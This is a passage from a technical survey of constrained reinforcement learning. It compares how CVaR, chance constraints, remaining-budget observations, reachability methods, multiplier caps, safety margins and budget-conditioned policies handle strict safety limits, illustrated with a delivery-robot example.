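| | CPO with yes-or-no cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the most reliable overall, but its return was far below that of unconstrained PPO, which earned 1,321 on the first task and 69 on the second. On the second task, the CVaR version met the rule as often as Canary and earned 60% more. Canary also failed to satisfy its own inequality in every run on the first two tasks. Most of those runs still met the 2% rule because the inequality is much stricter than the rule.

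For the same ℓ and ε, any policy that satisfies the mean-and-variance bound also has a CVaR of at most ℓ, and any policy with a CVaR of at most ℓ has a cost above ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes. The reverse doesn't hold, so the stricter constraints can exclude good policies.

The mean-and-variance bound can be easier to estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that with N episodes, the relative variance of the estimates grows like 1/(pN) for the yes-or-no cost, 1/(εN) for CVaR and 1/(fN) for their bound, where p is the share of episodes over the limit and f is the share with any cost at all. If the cost is a robot's battery use, every episode has some cost, so f is 1 and a stricter ε adds no noise to the estimate of the bound.

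The advantage disappears for collisions, because almost every episode has no collision cost and f is therefore as small as p. With a yes-or-no collision cost and ℓ = 1, the inequality simplifies to p ≤ ε, which is an ordinary budget. At ε = 0, the required distance from the limit is infinite unless the cost never varies. Canary doesn't accumulate a multiplier from one update to the next, but its weight on the variance, 1/ε − 1, is 999 at ε = 0.001.

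### Showing the agent its remaining budget

An agent can keep every single episode within budget more easily if it knows how much it has already spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the agent's observation. Without discounting, it starts at z₀ = d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

The agent earns its normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty n on every remaining step instead. Any standard algorithm can then train the agent without a multiplier.

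Suppose the delivery robot makes five trips per shift and may have two close passes. The shortcut earns 10 and leads to a close pass half the time, while the long route earns 6 and, in this example, never does. Under an ordinary budget of 2, the robot could take the shortcut four times and the long route once. It would earn 46 and average two close passes, but have more than two in 31% of shifts. If it can see its remaining budget, it can take the shortcut until it has had two close passes and then use the long route. It then never exceeds the budget, and its average return falls only to 44.25.

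The long route is a safe fallback here. If it had a 10% chance of a close pass, a robot with no budget left would have to choose between risking the trip and waiting until the shift ended. It would take the trip if the total penalty were below 60 points, because the 6 points from the trip would then be worth more than a 10% chance of the penalty. Once the robot exceeds its budget, it receives the same penalty whatever it does, so the objective no longer discourages further close passes.

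The penalty n therefore has some of the drawbacks of a fixed cost weight. In theory, as n grows, the solution approaches one that never exceeds the budget. But when Sootla and colleagues tested this on a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes over budget, and values of 10,000 and above increased it again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the normal rewards were between 0 and 1 in size.

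On a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, their versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions sometimes exceeded it. The researchers describe this as safety with probability one. But they tested five policies per method on 100 episodes each, and 500 episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 0.6%. That upper bound is six times the city's limit. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget of 20.

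With a zero budget, there is no multiplier that could diverge. The published code divides each cost by the budget d, so it can't run at exactly zero, but a budget of 0.5 is equivalent when the cost counts collisions. The observation then records only whether a collision has already happened. To get a rate of one in 1,000, the designer still has to try several values of n and measure the results.

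The designer can also postpone choosing the budget. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on random budgets between 5 and 100. These policies could then follow budgets of 40 and 80, and they stayed within them more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60. A designer could use such an agent to compare budgets without retraining for each one. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

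### A separate multiplier for every starting state

The remaining budget tracks what has happened within an episode. FAC, the method from Ma and colleagues described earlier, deals with where the episode starts. For every starting state s from which some policy can meet the limit, it requires

v_C(s) ≤ d,

where v_C(s) is the expected cost from s. Training maximizes the average over starting states of

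v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − d),

where v(s) is the expected return and λ(s) comes from FAC's multiplier network.

In theory, λ(s) grows to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit, so it is a useful warning sign. But like a single multiplier, it can also diverge in a state where the limit can be met only with no slack.

In practice, Ma and colleagues have to choose a cutoff above which λ counts as infinite. They use 2 in Safety Gym, based on the sizes of the predicted rewards and costs. Because one network sets λ for all states, raising it in hopeless states will tend to raise it in similar states where the robot could still be safe, which can make the robot too cautious there. Ma and colleagues report that their method remains sensitive to how they update this network and can still oscillate. To reduce this, they start training the network only once the predicted cost is close to the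 limit.

With these precautions, the method did well on three tasks in which robots had to keep their speed below 1.5. On the two-legged walker, it earned a reward of 1,651 at a speed of 1.30. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1,483 but broke the limit at 1.67, and PPO-Lagrangian earned only 460 at 1.50.

A limit of 0.001 from every starting state is stricter than the city's rule. Suppose one start in 100 has an unavoidable 5% chance of a collision and the rest have none. The overall rate is then 0.05%, which meets the rule, but the multiplier for the dangerous start grows without bound. With a limit of zero, the update can never lower any state's multiplier λ, so a state that was dangerous only under a poor early policy can keep a high multiplier after the policy improves.

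### Learning which states are already lost

Reachability methods learn from which states the agent can still avoid a violation. FDPI, which had almost no violations in the zero-budget experiments described earlier, works this way. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, start from a safety margin g(s), such as the robot's distance from the nearest person minus the minimum allowed. A negative margin is a violation. Leaving out the disturbances that they also consider, the safety value of a policy satisfies

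V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), E[V(s′)]},

where s′ is the next state. As γ approaches 1, and if nothing is random, V(s) becomes the smallest margin the agent will have from s onward. Taking the smallest margin instead of a sum means that safe steps can't make up for a violation.

The agent chooses actions using a second value, Q, which combines reward and safety:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[best next Q], safety value of a}.

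When γ is close to 1, the safety value acts as a ceiling on Q, so a large reward can't compensate for a future violation. The method uses no multiplier or budget. Training updates the safety value faster than Q because each change in Q changes the policy, and the safety value must be accurate for the current policy. Rao and colleagues prove that this converges when there are finitely many states and actions, and they report near-zero violations on simulated control tasks.

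The designer still has to choose the scale of g relative to the reward. If margins are small compared with returns, the ceiling applies even in safe states, and the robot concentrates on staying far from people instead of making deliveries.

Discounting can also make dangerous states look safe. Suppose the robot's margin is 5 until it reaches an unavoidable violation with a margin of −1. The equation gives V = 5 − 6γʲ at j steps before the violation. With γ = 0.99, V is positive 19 or more steps before the violation, so the state looks safe even though a collision is certain. Random events cause a similar problem because the equation averages over next states. A 99% chance of a value of 5 and a 1% chance of −1 average to 4.94, which also looks safe, although 1% is ten times the city's limit. Rao and colleagues' method can guard against this by using the worst possible disturbance, but only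 if the allowed disturbances include the rare event.

A yes-or-no barrier avoids averaging. The agent marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it has ever led to a violation, or to a state where every action is already marked, and avoids it from then on. Marks are never removed, just as a multiplier under a zero budget never decreases. But each action can be marked only once in each state, so with finitely many states and actions, the marking must eventually stop.

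This method works for "never" but not for "rarely". If the long route has a 10% chance of a close pass, the robot will mark it after about ten trips, and it would eventually mark a route with a one-in-a-million risk too. If people sometimes walk past the depot, the robot will mark even waiting there. The designer can then see from the marks that "never" is impossible, rather than having to infer it from a rising multiplier. With continuous states, however, the robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it would need a neural network to extend the marks to similar states, and the network could be wrong.

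### At most one collision in 1,000 episodes

The table shows how a designer could write the city's rule under each constraint, and what happens if the city changes it to "never":

| Constraint | Setting for one in 1,000 | If the rule becomes "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on unsafe steps | d = 0.001, stricter than the rule | λ can only rise |
| Chance constraint | δ = 0.001 | λ can only rise |
| CVaR, yes-or-no cost | ε = 0.01 and d = 0.1 | λ can only rise |
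| Mean and variance, yes-or-no cost | ε = 0.001 and ℓ = 1 | The bound requires an infinite distance from the limit |
| Remaining budget | d = 0.5, with n found by trial and error | No multiplier, but a finite n may allow some collisions |
| Per-state limit | d = 0.001 from every start, stricter than the rule | Every λ(s) can only rise |
| Reachability | None | No multiplier, but discounting and averaging can hide rare violations |
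| Yes-or-no barrier | None | The marks stop accumulating if there are finitely many states |

The chance constraint matches the rule best, and it doesn't require a new algorithm. The designer can add a flag to the observation that records whether a collision has happened, and assign a cost of 1 to the first collision only. Expected cost then equals the probability of a collision, so PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 0.001 enforces the rule as written. Later collisions in the same episode add no cost, so the designer may want to end the episode at the first one.

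Writing the rule correctly doesn't ensure that the agent will meet it. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, CPO with a yes-or-no cost had the correct 2% rule and broke it on all three tasks. A limit of one in 1,000 is harder to meet because the agent has so few collisions to learn from. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A robot that met the city's rule from the start would have about ten collisions in that time.

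Near misses are much more common than collisions, which favors methods that learn from a graded signal such as distance. Two examples are Rao and colleagues' safety margin and AutoCost's learned cost, which starts before the robot reaches a hazard. But keeping a certain distance in training is only a stand-in for avoiding collisions, so the designer still has to count collisions afterward. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets the city's rule takes about 3,000 test episodes without a collision.

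## What can be done when the budget is too tight or its right value is unknown?

A designer who keeps a budget on expected cost can still change how training uses it. The training budget can differ from the requirement, which is the amount of cost that people have decided to accept. The designer can set the training budget to any value that produces an agent that meets the requirement.

### Capping the multiplier

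The simplest way to stop the multiplier λ from growing without bound is to cap it. Spoor and colleagues list a cap of 100 for their PID update. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) sets a cap of 1,000 for its PPO-Lagrangian baseline agents.

These caps probably had no effect on the results. With Spoor and colleagues' step size, λ reaches 100 only after the agent has exceeded the budget by a total of about a million. If λ updates once every 20,000 steps, the agent would have to exceed the budget by about 570 at every update of a run, far more than their navigation agents did. In the other set-up, λ moves by roughly 0.035 per update, so it would take nearly 30,000 updates, or more than 500 million steps, to reach 1,000.

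If λ reaches its cap and stays there, the method becomes a fixed penalty. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of d = 0.05 and a cap of 50, but the correct multiplier is 60. At λ = 50, the long route scores 6 − 50 × 0.1 = 1 and waiting scores 0, so the robot takes the long route in every episode. Its expected cost stays at 0.1, twice the budget. The dual update would raise λ further, but the cap holds it at 50. A budget of 0.03 or 0.07 would lead to the same policy.

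The cap does limit the overspend, though. Call the cap Λ, let π be the best policy at λ = Λ, and let J* be the best return within budget. A policy within budget has no overspend to pay for, so π must have a penalized score of at least J*:

J_R(π) − Λ (J_C(π) − d) ≥ J*.

Rearranging gives

J_C(π) − d ≤ (J_R(π) − J*) / Λ.

For the robot, the right-hand side is (6 − 3)/50 = 0.06, and the actual overspend is 0.05. The argument assumes that some policy meets the budget, but not that any policy has slack, so it also works at a zero budget. A designer who can tolerate an overspend of 0.01 and knows that returns lie between 0 and 10 can set the cap to 10/0.01 = 1,000. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy at that multiplier, and finding it gets harder as λ grows.

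A stricter goal is a cap so high that the agent never trades avoidable cost for reward. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for a large enough multiplier:

λ > R_max / ((1 − γ) γᵀ H P).

R_max is the largest reward on a single step, T is the episode length, H is the smallest difference between two cost values, and P is the smallest probability of reaching a given state at a given step. R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest discounted reward an agent could gain, and γᵀHP is the smallest discounted cost it could save.

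Suppose the delivery robot's long route leads to a single close pass in one episode out of ten. Without discounting, the most it can earn is 10 and the least it can save is 0.1, so the formula gives 100, while the robot needs 60. The formula is much less practical for long episodes. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, H = 1 and P = 0.01, it gives about 27,000 for 100 steps and about 230 million for 1,000 steps. Nearly all of this increase is due to discounting, which gives a violation on the last step very little weight.

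The designer should check whether λ has reached the cap. If it has, and the cost is still above the budget, the agent is training on a penalty that nobody chose deliberately. Normalized multipliers, which Roy and colleagues used to stabilize training, need the same check because they also limit the weight of cost relative to reward.

### Training to a stricter budget

Even when a method meets its budget on average, individual training runs may exceed it. In Push, with a budget of 10, Spoor and colleagues' plain dual update had an average cost of 8.9, with a standard deviation of 3.7 across ten runs. If costs are roughly normally distributed across runs, nearly four runs in ten produce an agent that exceeds the budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train to stricter limits than they need.

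A tighter budget can greatly reduce return. For 95% of the Push runs to stay under a cost of 10, the average cost would have to fall to about 4 if the spread stayed the same. At a budget of 10, the agents had already lost 87% of the return they earned at 25.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, work out how large the margin should be. Written as a cost limit, their training constraint is

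J_C(π) ≤ d − κ,

where κ is the margin. A learned policy always misses its target by some error, and the margin has to be large enough to absorb it. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and so does κ, so four times as much data allows a margin half as large. Bai, Bedi and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has nearly the best possible return and zero expected violation of the original constraint.

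"Zero violation" means only that the expected cost is within budget. This expectation also averages over the randomness of training, so a single run can still produce a policy that is over budget.

The method requires strict feasibility, meaning that some policy has an expected cost below the budget by an amount φ > 0. The margin κ can be at most φ/2. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin lowers the best return by at most κ/φ, because the agent can follow this safe policy in a fraction κ/φ of episodes and the best policy within the original budget in the rest. This mixture keeps the expected cost at least κ below the budget.

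For the delivery robot at d = 1, waiting leaves a slack of 1. A margin of 0.1 could therefore reduce its return by up to a tenth, or 0.79, but the robot can meet the margin by taking fewer shortcuts, which reduces its return by only 0.21. At d = 0.05, a margin of 0.025 halves its return, and the robot has no way to meet the margin that loses less.

The slack φ also determines a safe cap on the multiplier. Bai, Bedi and colleagues prove that the optimal multipliers add up to at most 2/φ and let their algorithm search up to 4/φ, so the cap can't exclude them. In their experiment, an agent controls the arrival and service rates of a queue with room for five customers, and φ is 0.2, which makes the cap 20. Over 200 simulations, the agent trained with a margin satisfied both constraints and earned a similar reward to one trained without a margin. This is a small problem, and the algorithm needs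 a simulator that can start from any state and action.

Algorithms need more data when the slack φ is smaller. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample requirement that grows as 1/φ², as Hong and Tewari's does. It also cites a lower bound with the same factor for any algorithm that guarantees zero violation, so no such algorithm can avoid this growth.

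A margin doesn't help when the budget is zero and the cost is never negative. Any margin above zero makes the training budget negative, which no policy can meet. He et al. in effect used such margins when they set the budget to −0.1 and −1, and neither made a difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

Putting the margin in the cost function is more promising. If the robot must never come within one meter of a person, the designer can assign a cost to coming within two meters and allow a small positive budget for it. Strict feasibility can then hold, and the robot receives a cost signal before it breaks the one-meter rule. The designer still has to count how often the robot comes within one meter, because staying within the two-meter budget doesn't guarantee that it never does.

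### Changing the budget during training

An agent that faces a strict budget from the start may learn to avoid its task before it learns to do it safely. To reduce this risk, a designer can start with a loose budget and tighten it later. This also keeps early mistakes from inflating the multiplier. In the earlier example, the untrained robot took 50 unsafe steps per episode, which raised λ to 50 in 100 updates under a zero budget. If the budget is 50 during those updates and zero afterward, λ is still zero when the budget tightens, though it can grow after that.

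Simmer, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, also changes the budget during training. According to Ma, Ji and Gao, such schedules can improve performance, but they depend on an expert to plan the budget in advance. Their own algorithm, ACPO, sets the budget as it goes by alternating between two stages:

1. Maximize return while keeping cost within the current budget.
2. Minimize cost while keeping return at the level just reached. The cost at the end of this stage becomes the new budget.

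Neither stage can improve a policy that is already on the return–cost frontier. If the delivery robot always takes the shortcut, it can't earn more than 10, and it can't lower its cost without earning less. ACPO therefore has a third stage for when progress stops above the intended budget. This stage moves the current budget part of the way toward the intended one and finds the closest policy that meets the new budget. When progress stops far below the intended budget, ACPO raises the current budget instead.

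Ma, Ji and Gao compared ACPO with PPO-Lagrangian and with IPO, the method ACPO uses to solve each stage. IPO replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises steeply as cost approaches the budget. With a budget of 25 and five runs per task, the results were:

| Task | ACPO: cost | ACPO: return | IPO: cost | IPO: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
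| Car drives to goals | 26.9 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Car circles | 24.3 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 13.9 | 151.6 | 13.1 |
| Simple robot drives to goals | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.5 | 23.3 |
| Simple robot circles | 1.1 | 27.1 | 6.2 | 31.5 | 92.0 | 24.8 |

ACPO finished slightly over budget on both goal tasks, possibly because its third stage approaches the target from above and stops once it is close enough. Ma, Ji and Gao treat costs closer to 25 as better, so by their standard the ACPO car's 26.9 is better than the PPO-Lagrangian car's 21.0, but a designer who cannot exceed 25 would choose the PPO-Lagrangian car. ACPO's gains over IPO are also small compared with the variation between runs, and it did worse than IPO on the last task.

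The evidence from a simulated four-legged robot is stronger. The robot had to follow speed commands under eight constraints, each with a budget of 2, and every method satisfied all eight. ACPO earned a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO and 0.81 for PPO-Lagrangian. IPO with a budget that tightened on a preset schedule earned 0.86, almost the same as IPO with a fixed budget. With the schedule, IPO's reward rose early and then dropped as the budget tightened. ACPO's reward kept rising, probably because its second stage doesn't let the agent give up return to become safer.

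Starting with a loose budget allows more violations during training, so this approach suits simulators. The final budget should still match the requirement.

### Letting the optimizer buy more budget

A tight budget could also come with a price for exceeding it. Let F(d) be the best return at budget d, and suppose the optimizer can add x to the budget by paying h(x). It then maximizes

F(d + x) − h(x).

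Resilient constrained reinforcement learning, a method by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, searches for the policy and the budgets together. It puts a penalty, h, on loosening the budget, and keeps adding to the budget until one more unit would raise the penalty as much as the reward. At that point, the slope of h equals the slope of the frontier, the curve showing the best achievable reward at each budget.

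A cap on the multiplier is a special case of this method. With h(x) = 50x, the method raises the delivery robot's budget from d = 0.05 as long as the frontier is steeper than 50. The budget stops rising at 0.1, where the slope drops from 60 to 2.1, and the robot always takes the long route, as it did with a cap of 50.

A quadratic penalty such as h(x) = 1,000x² penalizes large relaxations more per unit than small ones. The robot relaxes its budget until the marginal penalty, 2,000x, equals the return of 60 it gains per unit of budget, so x = 0.03. Its budget becomes 0.08 and its return rises from 3 to 4.8, with a penalty of 0.9. Pulling λ back toward zero at each update, as Ding and Lavaei do, also amounts to a quadratic penalty on relaxation.

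An obvious objection is that training can now change the safety requirement. At the depot where pedestrians sometimes walk past, even waiting has an expected cost of 0.02, so a budget of d = 0.01 must be relaxed by at least 0.01. The frontier's slope just above 0.02 is 75, so with the same quadratic penalty the optimizer chooses a relaxation of x = 0.0375, which raises the budget to 0.0475. Nearly three-quarters of that relaxation is not needed for feasibility and only allows more deliveries.

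The result also depends on the scale of the reward. If someone doubles every reward, the slope becomes 150 and the budget rises to 0.085. The robot then comes too close to people almost twice as often, even though nobody changed a safety setting. Ramirez and colleagues favor budgets partly because raising one is a visible decision, and automatic relaxation loses that advantage.

The objection is decisive when the requirement protects people from serious harm and nobody would accept violations in exchange for more reward. It is much weaker for motor wear or extra energy use, which the designer is willing to trade off against reward. Calian and colleagues' 2020 meta-gradient method, which also softens constraints that an agent can't meet, is intended for cases in which violations are undesirable but not catastrophic.

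For a serious harm, the designer can separate the two reasons for relaxing the budget. The designer first uses training to find the smallest x that makes the budget feasible, ignoring reward. Whoever set the requirement then decides whether to accept that value of x, change the robot's surroundings (for example, by putting up a fence at the depot), or cancel the project.

### Training one policy for many budgets

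If the right budget is unknown, a designer can train a policy that takes the budget as an input and choose the number later. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by training a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The transformer predicts the next action from the recent history, a target for the return the rest of the episode should earn, and a target for the cost it may incur. The user sets both targets at the start, and the system subtracts each reward and cost from the matching target as it occurs.

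Such a model mostly imitates, so it can produce only combinations of return and cost that its data contain. Bai, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the targets and the results is at most of the order of

ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where H is the episode length, ε measures how random the environment is, and α is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that hit both targets. If α falls from 10% to 1%, the bound grows about 8.5 times. Asking for a high return at a low cost is therefore least reliable when few recorded episodes achieved both. As written, the theorem's inequality for cost limits only how far the cost can fall below the target, though the same kind of argument probably covers overspending too.

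The RCDT algorithm gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, and adds a cost penalty whose weight follows a dual update. It trains one policy per task, which was tested on 34 tasks at three budgets without retraining. Averaged over those budgets, its cost exceeded the limit on 5 tasks, compared with 11 for a version without these additions. TraC, which trains a separate policy for each budget, exceeded the limit on 4 tasks but had a lower average return than RCDT in all three groups of tasks. Using a single policy for all budgets therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance much.

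However, these averages don't show whether a policy adapts to its budget. The Safety Gym tasks use budgets of 20, 40 and 80, and the score is the average of cost divided by budget. A policy that ignores its budget and always has a cost of 30 gets ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe, although the policy exceeds the strictest budget by half. Showing whether a policy adapts requires reporting its cost at each budget separately.

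Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, warn of the same problem in training. If a constraint applies only to the average over all budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying under the generous ones. For example, if half of the episodes allow 10 steps and half allow 40, an agent that always takes 25 steps meets the average but exceeds every 10-step budget.

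They train language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks over many turns. The budget limits the text the model generates, the steps it takes or its calls to other software, and each turn's prompt states both the total and what is left. They compare several ways of rewarding the agent, where success is worth 1 and failure 0:

- **No credit.** An episode over budget earns 0, even if the agent succeeds.
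- **Fixed penalty.** An episode over budget earns −1, whatever the outcome.
- **Learned price.** Training keeps a separate price for each budget, raises it when the agent overspends often, and subtracts it from any episode over budget. The price can't exceed 1.

The limit on the learned price works like a cap on the multiplier. Suppose an agent can succeed 90% of the time by overspending and 20% of the time within budget. At a price of 0.5, overspending earns 0.4 on average and complying earns 0.2, so the agent overspends. Even at the maximum price of 1, an agent that is certain to succeed over budget and certain to fail within it earns 0 either way, so it has no reason to prefer complying. With the fixed penalty, complying is always better, and the reward with this penalty generally led to the best compliance in the experiments. A reward with a penalty that rises smoothly once the agent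 exceeds the budget most often led to the most successes within budget.

Agents trained with rewards that penalized exceeding the budget clearly outperformed those trained on success alone, and they also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. This is encouraging, but limits on steps or text are easier to enforce than limits on harm, because software can stop an agent that has used up its steps, but by the time a robot has used up its allowed collisions, it has already hit people.

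The closest equivalent for physical safety is the work of Sootla and colleagues, who train policies on random budgets and give them the remaining budget as an input. The choice of budget still needs a reason from outside the training run.

### Estimating an uncertain limit

Sometimes the limit exists but nobody has measured it precisely. In a constrained MDP with a stochastic threshold, the designer or agent sees only noisy samples of the limit and has to estimate it.

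Suppose the city wants to know how many close passes per trip pedestrians will tolerate. It runs trials in 25 neighborhoods and finds an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so the city can be about 95% confident that the true average is above 0.84. Training the robot with a budget of 0.84 instead of 1.0 lowers its return by about 0.34. With 100 trials, the lower limit would rise to about 0.92 and this reduction would halve.

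More precise measurement helps most where the frontier is steep. If the estimate were 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, the cautious budget would be about 0.034. That budget would reduce the robot's return from 3 to about 2, so more trials would be worthwhile.

The limit may also vary from day to day. Suppose an underwater vehicle's battery holds 2,500 watt-hours on cold days and 3,500 on warm ones. If the budget is set to the average of 3,000, the vehicle runs out of power on every cold day, and more data wouldn't prevent this. If someone can measure the battery before each mission, a policy that takes the budget as an input can use that day's limit. Otherwise the budget has to be 2,500.

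The samples should also come from the people or equipment the limit protects, not from what earlier agents achieved.

### A practical procedure

For a new task, these results support the following order of work:

1. **Find the lowest attainable cost.** Run the feasibility checks described earlier, from standing still to training on cost alone. If the requirement still looks out of reach, change the environment or the equipment, or take the problem back to whoever set the requirement.

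2. **Sketch the frontier.** Train at a few fixed multipliers spread over several orders of magnitude. For the delivery robot, runs at 1, 10 and 100 find the shortcut, the long route and waiting, and straight lines between those three points give the whole frontier. Each run also gives a ceiling, because no policy within budget d can earn more than the run's best penalized score plus λd. At d = 0.05, the lines give a return of 3 and the lowest ceiling is 5, so another run between 10 and 100 would be useful. If runs have trained badly, both figures can be too low.

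3. **Set the budget from the requirement.** Someone should write the requirement down before the first two steps, so that the frontier can't influence it. Then convert it to the right units, allowing for episode length and discounting. The frontier shows what the requirement costs in return and how expensive a margin would be. If the requirement is "never", a budget on expected cost is probably the wrong constraint.

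4. **Train, and record every adjustment.** Use a margin if there is slack. Set any cap from the overspend that would be tolerable, and check whether λ reaches it. Report the training budget and the requirement separately, so that a change to one can't pass for a change to the other.

5. **Test the agent that will be used.** Count violations per episode, under realistic conditions and with exploration set as it will be in use. An average over training runs isn't enough, because individual runs vary so much.

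The last step needs new episodes if the designer picks the best of several agents. Suppose ten agents each cause a violation in 1% of episodes, and each is tested for 300 episodes. Any one agent has only a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%. If the designer picks that agent, its clean record is due to luck, and a second set of 300 episodes would usually include a violation.
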